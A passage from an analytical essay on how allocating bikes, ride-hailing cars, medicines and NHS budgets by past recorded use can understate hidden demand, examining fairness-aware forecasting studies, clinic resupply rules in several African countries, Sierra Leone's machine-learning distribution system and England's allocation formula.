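Small corrections did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly. A light IFG penalty in Austin lowered the average error from 0.47 to 0.46, perhaps because it stopped the model from fitting noise, but it closed only 7 per cent of the IFG. Correcting for several characteristics at once reduced accuracy more. When Yan and Howe penalised gaps by race, age and education together in Seattle, removing about 90 per cent of the racial RFG increased the error by 20 per cent. Closing one gap can also reverse the other. In Austin, a strong IFG penalty reduced the IFG from 54 to 9 but changed the RFG from 76 in favour of White areas to 27 against them.

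The forecasting method also mattered. The recorded trips in the Seattle test months had a racial RFG of 113. Forecasts from an older type of neural network, which Yan and Howe trained separately for each square, had a gap of 281, about two and a half times as large. A company that used these forecasts to place bikes would have exaggerated the existing difference before any feedback began.

The method assumes that differences in demand between groups come from unequal access, advertising, technology or other effects of social inequality. That may be a reasonable starting point for race, but it is harder to defend for age, since some people over 65 will not want to cycle however many bikes are nearby. The penalty shifted forecast demand from Seattle's wealthy north-west to the south of the city in the hour that Yan and Howe mapped. Nobody moved any bikes in response, so the study cannot show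 whether people in the south would have ridden them.

### Making the percentage errors equal

Zheng and colleagues chose a standard that lets demand differ between neighbourhoods. They wanted the forecast to miss the same percentage of trips in each group. Their data cover ride-hailing trips in Chicago from November 2018 to December 2019, in 175 squares of one kilometre, 73 of which had a Black majority. The model predicted each square's trips in the next hour from the previous six hours. For recorded trips y and a forecast ŷ, they measured

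MPE gap = average of (y − ŷ)/y in Black communities − the same average elsewhere

MPE is the mean percentage error. A positive error means the forecast was too low, so a positive gap means the model underestimated demand more in Black communities.

The researchers made two changes to a standard neural network. Such a network usually predicts a square's demand partly from neighbouring squares, which it combines in the same way all over the city. Theirs gave more weight to neighbouring squares whose residents were similar in characteristics such as race, income and age. They also added a training penalty that grows when percentage errors rise or fall with the share of Black residents. In the published version, the method reduced the gap in errors between Black and non-Black communities by 67 per cent without reducing overall accuracy.

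A preprint of the same study has different results (its main model reduced the gap by 59 per cent) but gives more detail. The standard network's forecasts were on average 35 per cent too low in Black communities and 1 per cent too high elsewhere. With both changes, the forecasts were 12 per cent too low in Black communities and 1 per cent too low elsewhere. The average error across the city also fell slightly, so narrowing the gap did not reduce overall accuracy, at least as measured against recorded trips.

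In the preprint, a simple average of six earlier values for the same hour and day of the week had an average error of 1.41 trips in Black communities, compared with 1.81 for the standard neural network and 1.69 for the new network before the fairness penalty. The neural networks did better across the city because they were much more accurate in non-Black communities, where the standard network reduced the average error from 12.60 trips to 9.61. A company that looked only at city-wide error would have switched to a neural network and made its forecasts for Black communities worse.

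Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the underestimation to training models on percentage errors. Forecasting five trips when one takes place is a 400 per cent error, while forecasting one when five take place is an 80 per cent error. A model trained this way can reduce its measured error by forecasting too few trips in quiet areas.

Some of the gap may also come from how Zheng and colleagues measured it. A percentage error is undefined when there are no trips, so the calculation leaves those hours out. Suppose a quiet square has one trip in half of its hours and none in the rest. The correct average forecast is half a trip, but in every hour that is counted, that forecast appears 50 per cent too low. In a busy square that alternates between 80 and 120 trips, a forecast of 100 appears about 4 per cent too high on average. An unbiased model could therefore produce the pattern they found,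 although the neural networks' higher average errors in Black communities suggest that the measure does not explain the whole gap.

### From fairer forecasts to waiting times

A better forecast helps passengers only if it changes where the cars go. Guo and colleagues tested this by feeding their forecasts into the rebalancing software. They used New York trip records from February to June 2019 to forecast demand in Manhattan's 63 taxi zones at five-minute intervals, then simulated one day, 26 June, with 2,000 cars.

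They built fairness into both the forecasting and the rebalancing. The forecasting network treated zones as related if they were close together and had similar poverty levels and minority populations. Training could also penalise the network for forecasting too much demand and for percentage errors that varied widely between zones. The rebalancing software then gave each zone a weight between 0.9 and 1, with higher weights intended for outlying zones with more poverty and larger minority populations. The penalty for leaving a forecast request unserved was therefore about 11 per cent higher in the highest-weighted zone than in the lowest.

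The version that Guo and colleagues recommend as a balance of fairness and efficiency reduced the standard deviation of waiting times across zones from 22.52 to 21.06 seconds and the average wait from 89.83 to 89.39 seconds. Both improvements are too small for passengers to notice. They may not be reliable either, because Guo and colleagues tried 13 combinations of penalties on the same simulated day, and the best of 13 will usually look better on that day than it would on a new one. The standard deviation is also calculated across all zones, so it could fall without any improvement in the poorest ones.

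The simulation offers little support for the idea that bad forecasts cause unequal waits. When Guo and colleagues gave the software the true demand instead of a forecast, the standard deviation was still 22.07 seconds. Nearly all the difference between zones must have had other causes, such as distance from the places where cars become free. There was also very little shortage, with fewer than 2 per cent of requests going unserved. Manhattan with 2,000 cars is probably one of the easier places to give everybody a short wait. The simulation left out the Bronx and parts of Brooklyn, which stand out on Guo and colleagues' map of low demand and poverty.

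Zheng and colleagues were trying to stop forecasts from being too low, but Guo and colleagues' fairness method penalises forecasts that are too high. They reason that a car sent to meet a request that never comes is unavailable to somebody else, so it is better to be cautious when forecasts are uncertain. Their results for one day support this up to a point, since heavier penalties did not keep improving waits. Over many rounds, the effect would depend on which zones' forecasts were lowered. If cars were allocated in proportion to forecasts, lowering every zone's forecast by the same percentage would leave each zone's share unchanged, but lowering forecasts mostly in quiet zones would move cars away from them.

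In *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, Jusup and Pásztor (2025) apply a constraint on access to vehicles across regions at the rebalancing stage. Their method tries to serve as much demand as possible within that constraint, so a quiet area can keep some cars even when its forecast demand is low.

### Accurate forecasts of a shortage

All three forecasting studies measured accuracy against trips that took place, so a model could score perfectly and still reproduce a shortage.

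In the earlier example, the 160 cars settled at 60 in Hillside and 100 in Riverside, and the log showed 60 rides in Hillside and 100 in Riverside. Suppose the two districts have equal populations. The table applies the same proportional rule to two forecasts, one that matches the log and one that gives both districts the same demand per head.

| | Forecast of 60 and 100 | Forecast of 80 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
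| Gap in forecast demand per head | Riverside's is two-thirds higher | None |
| Error measured against the log | None in either district | Hillside 33 per cent too high, Riverside 20 per cent too low |
| Result if both districts want 100 rides | 40 people in Hillside have no car | 20 people in each district have no car |
| Result if Hillside wants only 60 rides | Everybody has a car | 20 people in Riverside have no car, and 20 cars stand idle in Hillside |

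Whichever of the last two rows is true, the forecast of 60 and 100 scores better on Zheng and colleagues' measure, and the forecast of 80 and 80 scores better on Yan and Howe's. The first measure is based on the assumption that the log is correct, and the second on the assumption that demand is equal, so each gives the wrong answer in one of the cases. To choose between them, the company would need the kind of evidence the Providence scooter study used, showing how often Hillside had no free cars.

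The example also affects how to interpret the loss of accuracy in Seattle and Austin. If low trip counts partly reflect a shortage, a forecast closer to latent demand will match recorded trips less closely. Some of the 5 to 11 per cent increase in error could therefore come from better estimates of latent demand, but it could equally be a real loss of accuracy, and the test data cannot distinguish between the two.

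Companies have better data than these researchers had. A ride-hailing app records requests that no driver accepts, which a database of completed trips leaves out, so censoring may distort a company's own forecasts less. The company still has no record of people who don't try to book because they expect no car to come.

None of the three studies followed a working system through repeated rounds of forecasting, allocation and new records. Yan and Howe, and Zheng and colleagues, compared forecasts with past trips without moving any vehicles. Guo and colleagues moved simulated cars, but the passengers came from a fixed day's records, and their later demand did not depend on how long they waited. All three studies leave out the effect of poor service on later demand, so they cannot show whether the supply response in a real city is strong enough to widen a gap.

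### Trips and waits in Los Angeles

Evidence on actual service is more mixed. In *The Equalizer*, published in Transfers Magazine, the transport researcher Anne Brown analysed all of the more than 6.3 million Lyft trips made in Los Angeles County from September to November 2016. Lyft served census tracts (small statistical areas) that were home to 99.8 per cent of the population. After allowing for other neighbourhood characteristics, Brown found no evidence of less service in low-income areas or in areas with any particular racial or ethnic majority.

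Users in low-income areas took 36 per cent more Lyft trips a month than those in high-income areas, according to Urbanism Next's *Could a Cap on Ridehailing Curb Equity Gains?*, also by Brown. The cheaper shared service accounted for 34 per cent of users in low-income areas and 22 per cent in high-income ones. Car ownership was the strongest predictor of use. A 10 per cent increase in the share of households without a car was associated with a 7 per cent increase in trips per user. These records seem to reflect people's need for transport, which a severe feedback loop would have hidden.

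However, these figures count trips per user, so they don't show how many residents use the service. If ten people in a neighbourhood of 1,000 each take four Lyft trips a month, they make 40 trips in total. If 200 people in another neighbourhood of the same size each take three, they make 600, yet the first neighbourhood has more trips per user. Poor service could therefore put most residents off while the remaining users still ride often. For this reason, Brown recommends that cities also measure the number of users per head. The 99.8 per cent figure shows that Lyft trips reached almost everywhere, but not how many people tried to get a car and failed.

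Residents of majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods took significantly fewer trips per person than residents of majority-White and majority-Black neighbourhoods. Brown suggests that some may have lacked a smartphone or bank account, and that habits of car use and carpooling may differ between groups. A shortage of cars could also contribute, but extra cars alone would do little for people who can't use the app. The literature review in *Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems* (2026) similarly cites studies of shared vehicles in which gaps persisted after operators put vehicles or stations in disadvantaged areas, because of cost, poor digital access or how the operators dispatched vehicles.

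Brown also measured waiting times by having 18 students request more than 1,700 Uber, Lyft and taxi rides from two places in central Los Angeles over nine weeks in late 2017. The students were matched on age, dress and app rating so that race, ethnicity and gender were the main differences between them. They waited an average of 5.6 minutes for ride-hailing and 24.3 minutes for taxis. Black students waited 64 seconds longer than White students for a Lyft and 52 seconds longer for an Uber, but ten and a half minutes longer for a taxi.

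A low neighbourhood forecast cannot explain these differences, because all groups of students requested cars from the same two places. Decisions by individual drivers are a more likely cause. Ride-hailing drivers cancelled on Black students about 4 percentage points more often, although nearly all students whose drivers cancelled got another car. The audit did not measure waits in outlying or poorer districts.

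Brown's data also come from a period when there were enough Lyft cars to reach most of the county. In the Urbanism Next article, Brown argues that a cap on vehicle numbers, such as the one New York introduced, could lead drivers to concentrate on richer areas, where they expect more and longer trips. This is only a prediction, but it is consistent with the two-district model, in which a gap closes by itself only if the shortage is mild. We would learn more about the loop from a test before and after a cap than from another comparison of forecasts.

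### Driverless taxis

With driverless taxis, a low forecast could reduce supply more directly, since the operator can send cars anywhere without persuading drivers to go. But the operator could also keep cars in a quiet neighbourhood more easily, because no driver would lose income by waiting there.

Accurate forecasts would not remove every difference in service, because some delays affect trips that the fleet is already making. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) measures such delays while comparing methods of coordinating driverless cars on the road networks of three cities. After allowing for trip length, it finds that some zones had repeatedly worse delays than others, and that these differences grew as demand and congestion increased. The differences depended more on where trips began than on where they ended.

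There is little public evidence on real driverless services, even though they are spreading quickly. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was open to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California requires operators to submit quarterly data, but Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles*, describes the public versions as "highly redacted" because the companies claim confidentiality. The public versions do include monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles. Between August 2023 and December 2025, Waymo's cars drove 46 per cent of their California miles without a passenger, according to MIT News's summary of Abdelhalim's findings. A state-wide total cannot show how many of those miles took cars towards poorer neighbourhoods, or how long people there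 waited.

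## What happens when clinics are supplied according to past consumption of medicines?

Many public health systems decide how much medicine to send to a clinic by averaging what it dispensed in recent months. A stockout lowers that average, so the next delivery can be too small. The harm depends largely on whether the warehouse can fill every order. If it can, the safety margin in the usual formula tends to correct a low average within a few deliveries, but otherwise a clinic may stay short for years. A forecasting system in Sierra Leone appears to have got more medicine to clinics that often ran out, though the evidence is a rise in consumption, which doesn't necessarily mean better access.

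### The order formula and its safety margin

The Kenyan Ministry of Health's *Quantification Job Aid* (2017), a guide for health workers who order contraceptives, sets out the usual calculation:

order = average monthly consumption × months of stock to hold − stock on hand

In the guide's example, a clinic dispenses 600 units in three months, or 200 a month. It orders every three months and keeps one extra month of stock as a buffer, so it aims to hold four months' worth, or 800 units. It still has 400 on the shelf, so it orders another 400.

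The guide also corrects for stockouts by dividing use by the share of time the medicine was in stock, as analysts do for bike stations. If the clinic had no stock on 30 of the 90 days, its monthly average rises from 200 to 300 and the order doubles, from 400 to 800. Joint Medical Store's *Procedure for Filling Order Forms* (2023), from a Ugandan supplier, makes the same correction to two months of records. The method works for any period, so if a clinic dispensed 300 units in six months but had no stock for two of them, its average is corrected from 50 a month to 75.

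Even an uncorrected formula can lift a clinic out of a shortage, because the buffer means the clinic orders four months of stock to cover three. Suppose a clinic gets 600 units for three months in which its patients would have used 900. It runs out after 60 days and reports an average of 200 a month. Its shelf is empty, so it orders four times 200, or 800. It dispenses all 800, reports 267 a month and orders 1,067, which is more than the 900 its patients will use before the next delivery.

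That only works if the supplier sends what the clinic orders. If the warehouse can fill just three-quarters of each order, the clinic that orders 800 gets 600, the same as before, so it orders 800 again next time and stays stuck, like Hillside with its 60 cars. With the stockout correction, it would order 1,200 and get 900, which is enough. But if every clinic corrected its orders, the warehouse could no longer fill three-quarters of each one. When medicine is scarce nationally, the correction changes how clinics share it but doesn't increase the total supply.

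A study from Zambia suggests that the feedback loop can be weak when the warehouse is full. In *The Impact of Inventory Management on Stock-Outs of Essential Drugs*, Leung, Chen and colleagues (2016) used photographs of stock cards from 145 clinics to simulate the supply of a malaria treatment. They warn of a self-perpetuating cycle of stockouts and small orders, but it had little effect in their simulation. Clinics met about 88 per cent of demand under Zambia's rule at the time, which aimed for four months of stock based on the last three months' use. Replacing recorded use with true demand, which is known only in a simulation, raised that share by less than 2 percentage points in most versions of the rule and by 5 at most. By comparison, one extra week of delivery time lowered it by 5 points.

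Seasonal changes in demand were the bigger problem. At the start of the malaria season, orders were too small because the rule based them on average consumption in the low-demand months just before it. Flooded roads then delayed the larger orders that followed. In one simulated year, a clinic had no stock from February to early April, when demand was highest, and by May it had about five months' supply that it no longer needed.

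Leung and colleagues assumed that the central warehouse never ran out, so the buffer could always work as intended, and that patients kept coming however often the clinic ran out of medicines. Those assumptions fit Zambia in early 2010, when clinics ran out even though the national warehouse had plenty, but they make the result a poor guide to countries where the warehouse also runs short.

### One record, several levels of demand

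The stockout correction assumes that people would have asked for medicine at the same rate on days when it was out of stock as on other days. It estimates demand at 75 units a month for any clinic that dispensed 300 units in six months and had no stock for two of them, but very different levels of latent demand could produce that record.

| What happened at the clinic | Latent demand of local patients, units a month |
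|---|---|
| Patients who found no stock went without, and came as usual when there was stock | 75 |
| Patients who found no stock came back for their medicine later | 50 |
| The clinic was also empty for half of the other four months, but nobody recorded it | 150 |
| A quarter of patients had stopped coming altogether | 100 |
| A fifth of the patients came from a neighbouring clinic that had run out | 60 |

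In the second row, the correction makes the estimate worse, because the uncorrected figure of 50 was right. This could easily happen with a medicine people take for years, but is much less likely with a treatment for a child's fever.

Partial stockouts, as in the third row, are easy to miss because many forms record only the stock on the last day of the month. A clinic that runs out on the 10th and gets a delivery on the 28th appears never to have been empty. A nurse may also stretch the last box by giving each patient one strip instead of three, so the clinic never runs out and the formula makes no correction. *What Was Lost* (Halgamuwe Hewage, 2025) presents a forecasting method for contraceptives that adjusts for both partial and complete stockouts, and argues that standard tools treat both as a lack of demand. Related work at Cardiff University describes periods when a clinic has stock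 but issues none. The records then show zero demand, and a correction based on days without stock does not change this.

The correction is also unreliable when a clinic had stock only briefly. If a clinic had stock on only five days out of 60 and dispensed 20 units on those days, the Ugandan formula gives 120 units a month. Three more patients in those five days, each taking one unit, would have raised the result to 138.

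The records needed for the correction often do not exist. In *Closing the Gap*, Prosser, Akhlaghi and colleagues (2026) collected vaccine stock cards from two districts of Mozambique and found that only 36 per cent were complete in one district and 8 per cent in the other. A clinic with too few staff to keep its stock cards up to date may also run out often, so the records are likely to be missing where the correction would make the most difference.

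The most serious failure is probably the loss of patients, because better record-keeping would not reveal it. Adhikari, Ranabhat and colleagues (2024) interviewed 59 health workers and managers in Nepal for *Procurement process and shortages of essential medicines in public health facilities*. One health assistant said that the health post estimates its needs from the previous year's stock levels, patients ask for more than that, the post can't supply it, and the official stock level then falls. Another said that a health post which used to see 50 to 60 patients now saw 10 to 20, because people had learned that they would not get their medicine. The Covid-19 pandemic, which was under way during the interviews, may also have kept some patients away. But if most of them have stopped coming, even a formula that corrects for days without stock will estimate only what the remaining 10 to 20 would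 have used.

*Contraceptive Stockouts*, a literature review by the Reproductive Health Supplies Coalition, similarly reports that stockouts may lead women to stop using a method and may reduce demand.

Patients who go elsewhere may also raise another clinic's recorded consumption. In Liberia, community health assistants treat children with malaria during household visits. *A Dynamic Inventory Rationing Model for Last-Mile Delivery of Medication* (Ata, Chen and Montgomery, 2026) models what happens when an assistant runs out and refers a family to the nearest health facility, which in Lofa County is more than five kilometres away on average. Some families go, and others go without treatment. An order based on doses dispensed would then count some of the villages' demand as the facility's and omit the children who never arrived. Nobody knows in general how many children this leaves out. In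 studies that the paper cites, fewer than 10 per cent of families completed such referrals in some places, while the completion rate was far higher in a Ugandan programme.

### Measuring lost consumption in Mozambique

Hasselback, Crawford and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid diagnostic test supply chain and consumption study in Cabo Delgado, Mozambique*, tried to estimate how much use stockouts had prevented. They followed malaria test kits at 15 health centres from October 2011 to May 2012. For each centre, they calculated the rate of use in periods when it had stock, applied that rate to the whole study, and compared the total with what the centre had actually used. Because they often could not tell which day a centre had run out, they treated any period that ended with no tests left as one with a possible stockout and calculated the normal rate from the other periods.

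Hasselback and colleagues called the difference "lost consumption". It averaged 78 per cent and ranged from zero to 149 per cent. They describe it as the share of overall need that went unmet, but a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so these must be percentages of recorded use. On average, for every 100 tests the centres used, they would have used about 78 more if they had never run out, which means about 44 per cent of the estimated demand went unmet.

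Correcting for lost consumption also changes how the centres compare. Paquite recorded 101 tests a month and Nakoto 117, so a rule based on recorded use would send them similar amounts. Adding lost consumption, which was 40 per cent of recorded use at Paquite and 149 per cent at Nakoto, raises the estimates to about 141 and 291 tests a month.

These figures are rough because only 13 centres had enough data and the method gives no margin of error. Hasselback and colleagues think they underestimated the loss, because a centre is more likely to run out when demand is high, so their normal rate comes mostly from quieter periods. The estimate also leaves out anyone who had already given up on the centre.

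The province's resupply rule could not account for any of this. Each month the district was supposed to bring a centre's stock up to twice its monthly consumption, but the consumption forms had no space for the number of days in stock. The monthly forms also missed most stockouts. According to the stock cards, which staff updated throughout the month, 59 per cent of centres had a stockout in an average month, compared with 17 per cent on the laboratory and pharmacy forms. The province's chief pharmacist had pointed out that reports ought to state how many days the consumption covered.

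Unmet demand was greatest at the busiest centres. An extra ten tests of recorded monthly use was associated with an extra 9 percentage points of lost consumption. This pattern is more likely to come from supply failing to keep up with the rainy season than from a loop in which quiet centres get less and less. Staff estimated that the use of tests could rise by as much as 300 per cent at some centres during that season. A centre that ran out early in the season recorded only what it had used up to that point, which held down its next delivery.

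### Senegal: past consumption with reliable deliveries

Senegal's experience shows that a rule based on past consumption does not have to leave clinics short of stock. Health workers there used to forecast their clinics' contraceptive needs, collect the supplies from a warehouse and pay in advance. Under the Informed Push Model, private delivery companies visited each clinic every month, counted the stock and topped it up to about three months' supply, based on the previous three months' consumption. Clinics paid only for what they had used.

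Hasselback, Dicko and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and addressing contraceptive stockouts to increase family planning access and uptake*, report that the delivery companies found a stockout at 1.9 per cent of 29,319 visits. Before the scheme, surveys had found that between 57 and just over 70 per cent of public facilities in six urban areas had run out of common methods such as pills and injectables. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the surveys covered a whole year and the visits recorded only what was missing on the day. A clinic with a 1.9 per cent chance of a stockout at each monthly visit has about a one in five chance of at least one in a year. The study also excluded shortages that began at national or regional warehouses, but the improvement still looks large.

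Consumption rose by 91 per cent over 35 months in the first three regions and by 118 per cent over 26 months in the next five. After the scheme reached all 1,394 public facilities, national consumption rose by another 48 per cent in about a year. Hasselback and colleagues take this as confirmation that reliable supply helps to create demand. They may well be right, but the study had no comparison group. During the same period, the government was promoting family planning and community organisations were running campaigns, some of which brought in more women than the delivery companies had planned for and caused stockouts.

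Relying on past consumption probably did so little harm because the top-up was large. A clinic that dispensed 30 units in each of the last three months and then ran out would get 90 for the next month. The delivery companies also asked staff about coming changes, which would not show up in an average of past use. Sudden rises in use caused 27 per cent of the remaining stockouts, and 2 per cent occurred at new clinics, which had no past consumption to average. Both kinds of stockout are to be expected under this rule.

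### Sierra Leone's forecasting system

Sierra Leone's government provides free medicines for pregnant women and children under five and delivers them to health facilities once a quarter. International donors supply 70 to 80 per cent of the essential medicines, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Using Machine Learning to Distribute Aid in Sierra Leone with Angel Chung*, so the amount available is limited and varies a lot. Some clinics had more than they needed while others ran out. *AI tool helps get needed medicine throughout Sierra Leone*, from CHIBE, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that 42 per cent of facilities' requests went unfilled.

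Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani worked with the government on a system that forecasts each facility's demand for each product and then divides the national stock. Penn Today reports that Chung designed the software to look like the spreadsheets that staff at the medical supplies agency already used. Officials can override its recommendations.

Understaffed clinics often fail to send in reports, so a model trained only on complete records would benefit clinics that were already better served. The system therefore forecasts for all facilities and products together, using multi-task learning. If clinics with good records use twice as much malaria medicine in the rainy season, the model can predict the same increase at a clinic that has reported only in dry months.

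The project's first author raises the concern in *Deploying Decision-Aware Machine Learning for Real-World Health Systems* that poor areas may not follow the same pattern as richer ones. To guard against this, the researchers gave the model a baseline for each clinic that does not depend on the clinic's own records. They estimated which areas each clinic serves from travel times and satellite images of vegetation, which indicate where people are active. The model then used census counts of women and young children in those areas to estimate how much medicine the clinic would need.

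The baseline is a catalytic prior, which works roughly like adding invented records from a simple model to the real ones. Suppose a clinic's population suggests 200 units a quarter, its own records average 60, and the baseline carries as much weight as four quarters of records. The forecast is 153 if the clinic has reported for two quarters and 83 if it has reported for 20. These weights are only illustrative, but they show that a baseline of this kind helps a clinic with few records much more than one that has reported low consumption for years because its shelves were empty.

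The last part of Chung and the Bastanis' method, decision-aware learning, gives more weight in training to forecast errors that would change the allocation and leave patients without medicine. Suppose two clinics will each need 100 units next quarter. The first has 200 in stock and the second has 20. If the model forecasts 70 for both, the error at the first clinic is harmless, because that clinic needs no delivery either way. At the second, the system sends 50 units instead of 80, and 30 units of demand go unmet. Ordinary training would count the two errors equally, but decision-aware learning counts the second more heavily, which focuses training on clinics that are likely to run short.

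This should help under-served clinics, but only if the system can identify them. A clinic with 40 units in stock and recorded use of 30 appears well supplied, even if its patients would have used 100. Its forecast errors would then get little weight, which is one reason the population baseline matters.

Visiting clinics changed the researchers' thinking about whether to give priority to rural clinics or to preventing stockouts at larger facilities. They found that small clinics were often unreliable or completely closed, and that patients travelled to the larger facilities when they urgently needed care. Medicine sent to a closed clinic would therefore not have helped patients, and some of the demand recorded at a large facility came from the villages around it.

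### Results in five districts

The government first used the system in five districts. The researchers estimated its effect using synthetic difference-in-differences, which builds a comparison group from places without the system. The method gives more weight to places where consumption had previously followed a similar trend to that in the five districts. If consumption later rose from 100 to 130 in the five districts and from 100 to 110 in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 20 units, or about 18 per cent.

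Consumption of the products the system allocated rose by an estimated 19 per cent. The increase was 32 per cent at facilities that served poorer and more remote populations and had often run out of stock. CHIBE reports that this did not come at the expense of urban facilities. The government has since extended the system to the whole country, where it covers more than 70 products and costs $30 a month in server fees.

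This is much stronger evidence than the rise in Senegal, because the comparison group controls for changes that affected the whole country. It is also direct evidence of hidden demand, because the extra deliveries would have stayed on the shelf if patients at the poorer facilities had wanted no more medicine than was recorded. None of the ride-hailing forecasting studies provided direct evidence of this kind.

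It would still be useful to know how much more medicine those facilities received. If their supply rose by 40 per cent, a 32 per cent increase in consumption means the supply response was about 0.8. If it rose by 25 per cent, the response was above 1, and patients were probably returning to clinics they had given up on.

The comparison has weaknesses too. With only five districts, a local event such as a new aid programme could affect the result. The estimate also depends on the comparison districts being unaffected by the system. If the extra medicine for the five came out of the other districts' supply, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the benefit. Every district now uses the system, so the country has no untreated group with which to measure its later effects.

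Consumption is a reasonable measure of access when clinics have been running out, because a patient can't take medicine that isn't there. But it counts everything that leaves the shelf, so a box sold privately could look like one given to a patient. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative mentions an illicit trade in medicines between government hospitals, importers and retailers. Consumption could also appear to rise because staff fill in their forms more carefully once they know that the forms affect deliveries. Neither seems likely to explain the whole increase. A count of patients treated, or of patients who left without medicine, would help show whether access improved.

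### Testing a forecast against what clinics dispensed

As in the ride-hailing studies, a backtest, which compares forecasts for a past period with what happened, can make a forecast that is too low look accurate. If clinics ran out of medicines during the period, a forecast that matches what they dispensed underestimates demand.

Prosser and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting vaccine doses in Gorongosa district, Mozambique, in 2023. The traditional method uses official population estimates based on the census. The alternative uses the number of babies who, in the previous year, received BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine given soon after birth. On average, the census forecasts were 20 per cent below the number of doses that facilities gave, and the BCG forecasts were 12 per cent above it.

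But facilities were often out of vaccine. Over three months of that year, 27 per cent of month-end stock records showed none left of the vaccine in question. Suppose that, with full stock, facilities would have given 112 doses for every 100 they actually gave. The BCG forecast of 112 would then be right, and the census forecast of 80 would be 29 per cent too low instead of 20. The BCG method's apparent excess might therefore be waste or unmet demand, but the backtest counts it as error either way.

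The study did contain some evidence of the missing doses. Children in Mozambique should get four vaccines at the same visit when they are two months old. In August, one facility gave 103 first doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough but only 88 of the polio vaccine, so at least 15 children who apparently came for vaccination missed a polio dose. Across facilities, such gaps were larger where stockouts were more common. This does not prove that stockouts caused the gaps, since staff may overlook a dose and parents may refuse one. The comparison also leaves out children whose parents stayed at home.

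The results also show that population baselines, like the one in Sierra Leone, can underestimate need. A census baseline avoids the effect of past stockouts, but in Gorongosa it would have left facilities with less vaccine than they used. Census estimates can miss births and people who have moved, particularly in small areas. The BCG count is more up to date but depends on babies reaching a health facility. About 65 per cent of births in Mozambique take place in one, and where the share is lower, the method could undercount the children the health service already fails to reach.

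## Do health budgets based on past spending penalise people who went without care?

England divides most of its health budget among regions using a formula that estimates need largely from the care people have used in the past. A region does not automatically lose money when its residents use little care, whereas a clinic that gets medicines according to its own past consumption can receive less after running out. The formula removes the measured effects of distance and waiting times. It can still miss illness that no hospital has recorded, and the size of the adjustment for this is a matter of judgement. In the United States, an algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness gave Black patients too little priority, but a payment formula that overestimates their spending can benefit them.

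### How England estimates need

NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) explains how the health service sets budgets for integrated care boards (ICBs), the regional bodies that plan and pay for most care. Each ICB's target budget depends on how many people are registered with its general practices and how much care they are likely to need. In the part of the formula that covers hospitals, a person aged 85 or over counts for about ten times as much as one aged 20 to 24. The formula only shares out a fixed national budget and does not estimate how much care the country needs in total.

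General and acute hospital services, such as operations, outpatient appointments and emergency visits, make up 60 per cent of the core formula's estimate of need. NHS England's *Update of the formula for general and acute hospital services* (2022) describes how analysts built this part. They priced the hospital care that each person registered with a general practice in April 2018 received over the following year. They then looked for characteristics that predicted the cost, including age, sex, ethnic group, household type and diagnoses from hospital stays in the previous two years. The model accounts for 89.4 per cent of the variation in costs between general practices. This figure measures how well the model predicts spending, which does not include the care that people went without.

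People also use more hospital care when it is easier to get. The model therefore includes supply variables, such as travel time to hospitals, waiting times and numbers of beds. When NHS England calculates the targets, it sets all of these to the national average, so that having distant or full hospitals does not lower an area's target.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the analysts find that

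cost per head = 400 + 600 × need + 200 × access

where costs are in pounds and access is zero at the national average. Two areas both have a need of 1.5, but access is +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, so their recorded costs are £1,400 and £1,200. With access set to zero, both get a target of £1,300. A budget that simply followed past spending would have kept the £200 gap.

The method depends on areas with similar need but different access, because the analysts use them to estimate the 200. If the places with the worst access were always the sickest, the analysts could not separate the effect of access from the effect of need.

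The formula is also less prone to a feedback loop than the systems in the earlier examples, because its weights come from the whole country. If one town loses a hospital ward and its residents use less care, the national relationship between age and cost barely changes, so the town's target stays about the same. A bike operator could similarly forecast Hillside's trips from its population and the city's average number of trips per resident, instead of from Hillside's own log.

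National weights don't help people who face the same barrier everywhere, though. Suppose people in poor neighbourhoods need 30 per cent more hospital care than others of the same age but get only 10 per cent more, because many of them cannot take time off work. If none of the supply variables measures that barrier, the model will give poor neighbourhoods a weight only 10 per cent higher, in every region.

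The correction for access can also remove real differences in need. One of the supply variables is a flag for the local commissioning group responsible for each patient (ICBs replaced these groups in 2022). The flag captures differences in local capacity and referral habits, but also any extra illness in an area that the other variables miss. Setting it to the national average then removes the effect of that illness from the target too.

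For general practice, NHS England instead measures need by the number of minutes that staff had patients' electronic records open, using data on about two million patients. People in the Health Foundation's poll who gave up on getting an appointment would have added few minutes or none. The model partly allows for this by including neighbourhood deprivation as a sign of need, but the weight it gives to deprivation is estimated from the same minutes.

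Extra money for an ICB may not reach the practices with the sickest patients either, because a separate formula sets core payments for most practices. According to *Implications of incorporating morbidity into primary care workload models*, that formula accounts for age, sex, mortality, rurality and residential care, but not directly for patients' illnesses.

### Illness that no hospital has recorded

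Setting access to the national average does not correct the measure of need. The most important predictors of hospital costs are age and past diagnoses. The analysts took the diagnoses from records of hospital admissions, so people who were never admitted have none recorded.

The table adds a third area to the example. Area C has the same records as area B, but some of its sick residents have never had a diagnosis.

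| Area | True need | Need in the records | Access | Recorded cost per head | Target per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | £1,400 | £1,300 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | £1,200 | £1,300 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.5 | £1,200 | £1,300 |

A target based on area C's true need would be £1,480. The formula adjusts for the area's poor access but not for its missing diagnoses, so the target it sets is £180 too low. The real model depends less on diagnoses than this example does, because it also uses information such as how many people in a neighbourhood receive benefits.

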